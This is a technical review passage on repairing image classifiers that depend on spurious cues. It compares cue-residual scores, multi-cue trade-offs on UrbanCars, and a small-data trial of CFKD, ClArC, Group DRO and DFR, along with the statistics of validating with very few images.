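Group accuracies are more informative than overall accuracy. Accuracy in the groups where the cue doesn't match the class shows whether the network still depends on the cue, and accuracy on images without the cue shows whether the repair did damage. But the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that such tests mainly confirm that a model avoids a known cue. They don't show what the model uses instead.

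### How much of the cue's effect remains

Group accuracy measures only whether answers are right or wrong, so a cue can still change the logits a lot without affecting it. A more direct check is to compare the repaired network's predictions for an image with the cue and a copy without it. Wang and Lu's normalised cue residual is the distance between these two predictions divided by the same distance before the repair. A score of 0 means the cue no longer has any effect, and 1 means the repair did not reduce the effect.

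They used the score on Waterbirds, where the background is the spurious cue, and compared their repair with two standard ones. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains the network with extra weight on whichever groups currently have the highest loss. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a set with the same number of images from each group. The table averages the results for a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

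| Repair | Worst group accuracy | Cue residual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 0.89 |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 0.64 |
| DFR | 89.8% | 0.61 |
| Reset at the best fixed layer | 91.4% | 0.27 |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 0.14 |

Group DRO and a reset at a fixed layer have nearly the same worst-group accuracy but very different residuals. Apparently, a network can classify most difficult images correctly while the background still strongly influences its predictions. However, an unrepaired network should score 1 by the definition of the residual, so it is unclear what 0.89 means or how to read the scores for Group DRO and DFR. Evidence Reset also has a built-in advantage because its training objective includes matching the prediction for the copy without the cue.

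Evidence Reset grew out of the layer-by-layer experiment in which Wang and Lu replaced the activations at the cue's location. For each layer $l$, they compute

$$W_l=\frac{z(x)-z_l(x)}{z(x)-z(x')},$$

where $z(x)$ is the logit of the predicted class, $x'$ is the copy without the cue, and $z_l(x)$ is the logit after the replacement at layer $l$. If erasing the cue from the picture lowers the logit by 3 and the replacement lowers it by 0.6, $W_l$ is 0.2. Wang and Lu consider a cue "locked in" once $W_l$ stays at or below 0.2 for three layers in a row. This happened for 86% to 93% of the images and cues they tested, typically between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. Because the depth varied between images, Evidence Reset has one small network choose the layer for each image and another fill in the activations the cue's location would have had without it.

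Erasing a cue from the picture removes its effect, since that is how Wang and Lu measure the effect, but erasing it from its original location late in the network does not. The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than the paper's subtitle, which suggests that classifiers keep using cues after their removal. Someone checking a repair should start from an edited picture and follow the edit's effect to the output. The method needs a mask of the cue for every image and, during training, a copy of the image without the cue, so it cannot help with a cue nobody has found.

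### Repairs that strengthen another cue

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars to find out what happens when a classifier relies on two cues and a repair targets only one. Each picture shows a car on a background, with another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside it. The classifier has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background matches the type of car in 95% of the pictures, and so does the object. The two cues vary independently, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of the pictures.

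The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network loses when the background, the object or both are misleading, compared with its accuracy on pictures distributed like the training data.

| Repair | Cues with labels | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| DFR | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
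| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| DFR | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| DFR | Both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

Whenever the repair had labels for only one cue, the network became more sensitive to the other. Worst-group accuracy would not have revealed this, because the worst group is the one where both cues mislead, and accuracy on that group improved after all six repairs.

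Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the pattern with a linear model that adds up the contributions of the valid feature and the cues. Suppose the shape of the car contributes 2 points towards the right answer, and the background and the object contribute 3 and 2 points towards whichever class they suggest. A picture with a misleading background and a helpful object scores $2-3+2=1$, so the classifier gets it right. Removing the object's influence lowers the score to $2-3=-1$, and the classifier gets the picture wrong because the object no longer offsets the background. When both cues mislead, removing the object's influence raises the score from $-3$ to $-1$, but the answer is still wrong. In this model, repairing one more cue never lowers worst group accuracy, but it can greatly lower accuracy in other groups.

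Alavi saw the same pattern in real networks, which are not linear, using photographs of birds with two planted cues, the background and a watermark. Training on copies with changed backgrounds raised worst group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Varying the watermark instead lowered accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. With both kinds of edit, worst group accuracy reached 98.2%. Alavi advises reporting the accuracy of every group, not only the worst, which takes little effort and would have exposed the problem in UrbanCars.

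Evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Li and colleagues added a watermark to every validation image, like the Chinese one found on carton pictures, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. They then retrained the last layer of a similar network on pictures with altered textures, to make it rely less on texture. Adding the watermark raised that network's accuracy on cartons by 30 points before retraining and 36 points after. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the difference is three pictures.

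### A trial with eight images per small group

Delzer and Bender tested the whole procedure, from labelling the cue to measuring the repaired network, with about as little data as a small medical study might have. Three of their datasets appeared earlier in this report: the synthetic Squares, the ovarian follicles, and the celebrities with blond hair, where gender is the cue. In the fourth, the network has to recognise smiling celebrities, whose photos usually have a more opaque watermark than the others. The fifth, Camelyon17, contains images of tissue with and without breast cancer from two hospitals, and the colours differ between the hospitals.

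Every dataset except Follicles came in two versions of 1,000 images, each split into 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, the cue pointed to the wrong class in 2% of the images of each class. In the asymmetric version, half the images of one class had the cue and only 2% of the other class did. Each of these 2% groups therefore had eight training images and two validation images. Follicles had 1,205 training images, with 93 in its smallest group. The test sets were mostly much larger and balanced. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained from scratch.

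### Group labels from SpRAy

Group DRO, DFR and the ClArC repairs need labels for the cue, so Delzer and Bender applied each of them with the true labels and, where possible, with labels from SpRAy. On symmetric Squares, where the cue is the brightness of the background, SpRAy mislabelled only about 3 of 1,000 images. On the smiling celebrities, it put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with an opaque watermark. Only six of them belonged there, and SpRAy missed another four that did. A CAV estimated from this group would mostly reflect faces with a faint watermark.

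They obtained no usable labels for gender, for the asymmetric smiling dataset, or for one class in symmetric Camelyon17. On Follicles, between 63% and 97% of the labels in each group were right.

Even these labels took a lot of manual work. Four standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, possibly because the groups differed so much in size, so the researchers plotted the spectral embedding with many different settings and drew the clusters by hand. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same clusters. Some of the clearest attribution maps gave poor clusters, while rather unclear maps of Squares gave very good ones.

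Sometimes SpRAy grouped the images by a feature other than hospital or gender. In symmetric Camelyon17, a few images had a black bar across part of them, and all of these showed healthy tissue. In the blond-hair dataset, the clusters often followed background colour. Delzer and Bender treat these as failures because they needed labels for hospital and gender. An auditor with no particular cue in mind might have found these clusters useful, since both features may have been predictive in such small samples. Nobody tested whether the networks used these features. If they did, accuracies for each hospital or gender group would not show whether a repair had increased that reliance.

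### Comparing the repairs

The best repair in the trial was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which creates its own training data to help the classifier separate real features from spurious ones. A generative model alters each image until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher judges whether the new image really shows the other class. If the prediction changes to "smiling" only because a watermark became more opaque, the teacher rejects the change, and CFKD adds the image to the training data with its original label, "not smiling".

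The table gives average group accuracy on the test images. Where there are two numbers, the first is for a repair that used the true labels and the second is for one that used SpRAy's labels.

| Dataset | No repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 52.1 / 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 73.9 / 68.8 |
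| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.8 / 77.5 |
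| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 |

CFKD ranked first on six of the nine datasets and was the only repair that clearly reduced the reliance on gender. On symmetric Squares, accuracy on the worst group was 88.3% with CFKD, compared with 53.6% with RR-ClArC and 37.3% with P-ClArC.

The comparison favours CFKD in two ways. Bender led the development of the method, described in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025), so a trial by another group would be valuable. More importantly, the teacher in the trial was a network trained on a version of the data with groups of equal size, so it had learned from the kind of images that the other methods had to do without. A human expert could replace the network, and Bender and colleagues provide for this, but with four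 altered pictures for each of 1,000 images, the expert would have to make 4,000 judgements.

DFR and Group DRO were tested under unusual conditions. DFR is meant to use images that the network has not seen. Here it had 32 images from the training set, eight per group, and in most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, so DFR could learn almost nothing from them. With 93 images per group on Follicles, DFR gained ten points. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that was already trained. P-ClArC also included further training after the projection, so its scores don't measure the effect of the projection alone.

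The ranking of the methods reversed on asymmetric Camelyon17. With the true labels, DFR, Group DRO and P-ClArC each gained about six points in average group accuracy, while RR-ClArC and CFKD gained nothing. Under CFKD, average group accuracy stayed at 75.4%, but worst group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. RR-ClArC raised worst group accuracy to 54.9%, although its average was slightly lower. The altered tissue images looked plausible to Delzer and Bender, who could not work out what had gone wrong. CFKD failures are hard to diagnose in the fields where repairs matter most, because only a pathologist can judge whether such an image shows a tumour.

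SpRAy's labels usually led to worse repairs than the true labels, but not always. On symmetric Squares, the two sets of labels were almost identical, yet RR-ClArC scored 79.6% with one and 86.8% with the other. The labels can hardly explain this seven-point difference, so the one-point gap between P-ClArC and RR-ClArC on the same dataset is too small to show which method is better.

### Choosing settings with two images per group

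The likely cause is the way Delzer and Bender chose the final networks. Both ClArC repairs require choosing a layer and a type of CAV, and RR-ClArC also requires choosing a penalty strength. Delzer and Bender tried every combination, with penalty strengths from 0.1 to ten million, and kept the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. When a small group has two images, a single image changes that average by 12.5 points.

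Suppose a search over the settings produces 200 networks. In both small groups, 190 have a true accuracy of 50% and the other 10 have 90%. If errors on different images are independent, a network with 50% accuracy gets all four validation images right one time in 16, and a network with 90% accuracy does so about two times in three. About 12 poor networks and 7 good ones will then have perfect scores. A developer who picks one of these 19 is more likely to get a poor one, and a longer search doesn't help if it adds networks of both kinds in the same proportion.

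In several cases in the trial, selection on the validation images missed a better network. For P-ClArC on asymmetric blond hair, the first layer scored best on the validation images, but the sixth was best on the test images. On Follicles, the chosen network used a separator as its CAV and scored 76.6%, while the same settings with a pattern-based CAV would have given 81.1%. For RR-ClArC on the smiling celebrities with SpRAy's labels, the search produced a network about as good as the one found with the true labels, but it ranked twelfth on the validation images. Group DRO gave steadier results, probably because it had only one important setting to tune, which left fewer chances to pick a network that scored well by luck.

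A developer may therefore be able to edit a network without disambiguating data, but needs such data to tune and check the edit. P-ClArC can estimate its CAV from a single class, and SHIFT relies on a person's judgement of which features are valid. Neither method shows which layer works best or whether the edited network now recognises a car with a horse tag. More images of the usual kind can't settle these questions either, because, as Alavi points out, two different accounts of how the data arose can fit the same training data perfectly and still differ on every group in which a cue misleads.

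### When there are almost no disambiguating data

A few disambiguating images can reveal that a repair failed badly, but they are too few to show that it succeeded. If a network classifies two such images correctly, its true error rate in their group could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. With eight images and no errors, the upper limit is 31%. To estimate an accuracy of around 80% with a standard error of five percentage points, an auditor needs about 64 images from the group.

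The few real examples are therefore best kept for one final test rather than used for tuning. A developer can fix most settings in advance and compare the remaining candidates on edited images, which are easy to make for a tag or a watermark.

Alavi's method, PEEL, uses such edits to find the cues, repair the network and check the result without any group labels. A type of edit, such as a new background or an added watermark, counts as evidence of a cue only if it changes the logits more than a harmless edit does. Counting changed predictions instead can miss cues. In a test with eight planted cues, changing one rarely changed the prediction because the other seven outweighed it, and this count revealed no cues in three of five runs. The changes in the logits revealed all eight. The harmless edit should be of the same kind as the edit being tested, for instance one water background exchanged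 for another. When Alavi used flips and crops for comparison, a version of the method that proposes its own candidate cues wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 harmless edits.

The edits also need checking. If an edit changes the bird as well as the background, the picture has the wrong label, and training on it teaches the network to ignore the bird. When 5% of the pictures with new backgrounds had such errors, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. A person can guard against this by inspecting a sample of each type of edit. If 50 sampled edits of one type have no faults, the error rate for that type is probably below about 6%.

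Exact edits are possible only when somebody can separate the cue from the rest of the picture. Alavi also tried edits made by generative models, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the birds with two cues, compared with 98.0% for exact edits. The generated edits rarely damaged the bird, but most did not change the type of background. For blond hair and gender, they brought no improvement over ordinary training.

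If the edits are good, they also give a limit on the repaired network's error. Leaving out the allowances for sampling error, the limit is

$$e+\max_t\frac{c_t}{1-\delta_t},$$

where $e$ is the error rate on ordinary images, $c_t$ is the share of predictions that change under edits of type $t$, and $\delta_t$ is the highest plausible share of faulty edits of that type. With an error rate of 2%, 3% changed predictions and at most 6% faulty edits, the limit is about 5.2%. In Alavi's tests on birds the limit held every time, but it was loose, at 7.8% to 8.9% for a measured error of less than 2%. It applies to pictures with one edited cue at a time, averaged over all of them. It says nothing about cues that nobody edited, or about a group in which the cue always points to the wrong class.

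In place of group accuracy, CFKD uses "feedback accuracy", the share of altered validation images that the teacher accepts as real examples of the new class. Bender and colleagues use it to choose between versions of the repaired network. It needs no labels for the cue, and it can reveal a cue that nobody suspected, because the teacher sees what the generative model changed. But it measures how well the classifier agrees with the teacher on generated images, so it is only as reliable as the teacher and the generative model.

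For a cue that nobody can edit convincingly, such as the size of a follicle, the best test is still a set of real images that are exceptions to the usual pattern. The Follicles dataset contains 117 small growing follicles. Delzer and Bender set aside a tenth of the images for testing, so the test set has only about 12 of these follicles, and one mistake changes the accuracy on them by about eight percentage points. Setting aside 64 would give a useful estimate but leave only 53 for training and validation.
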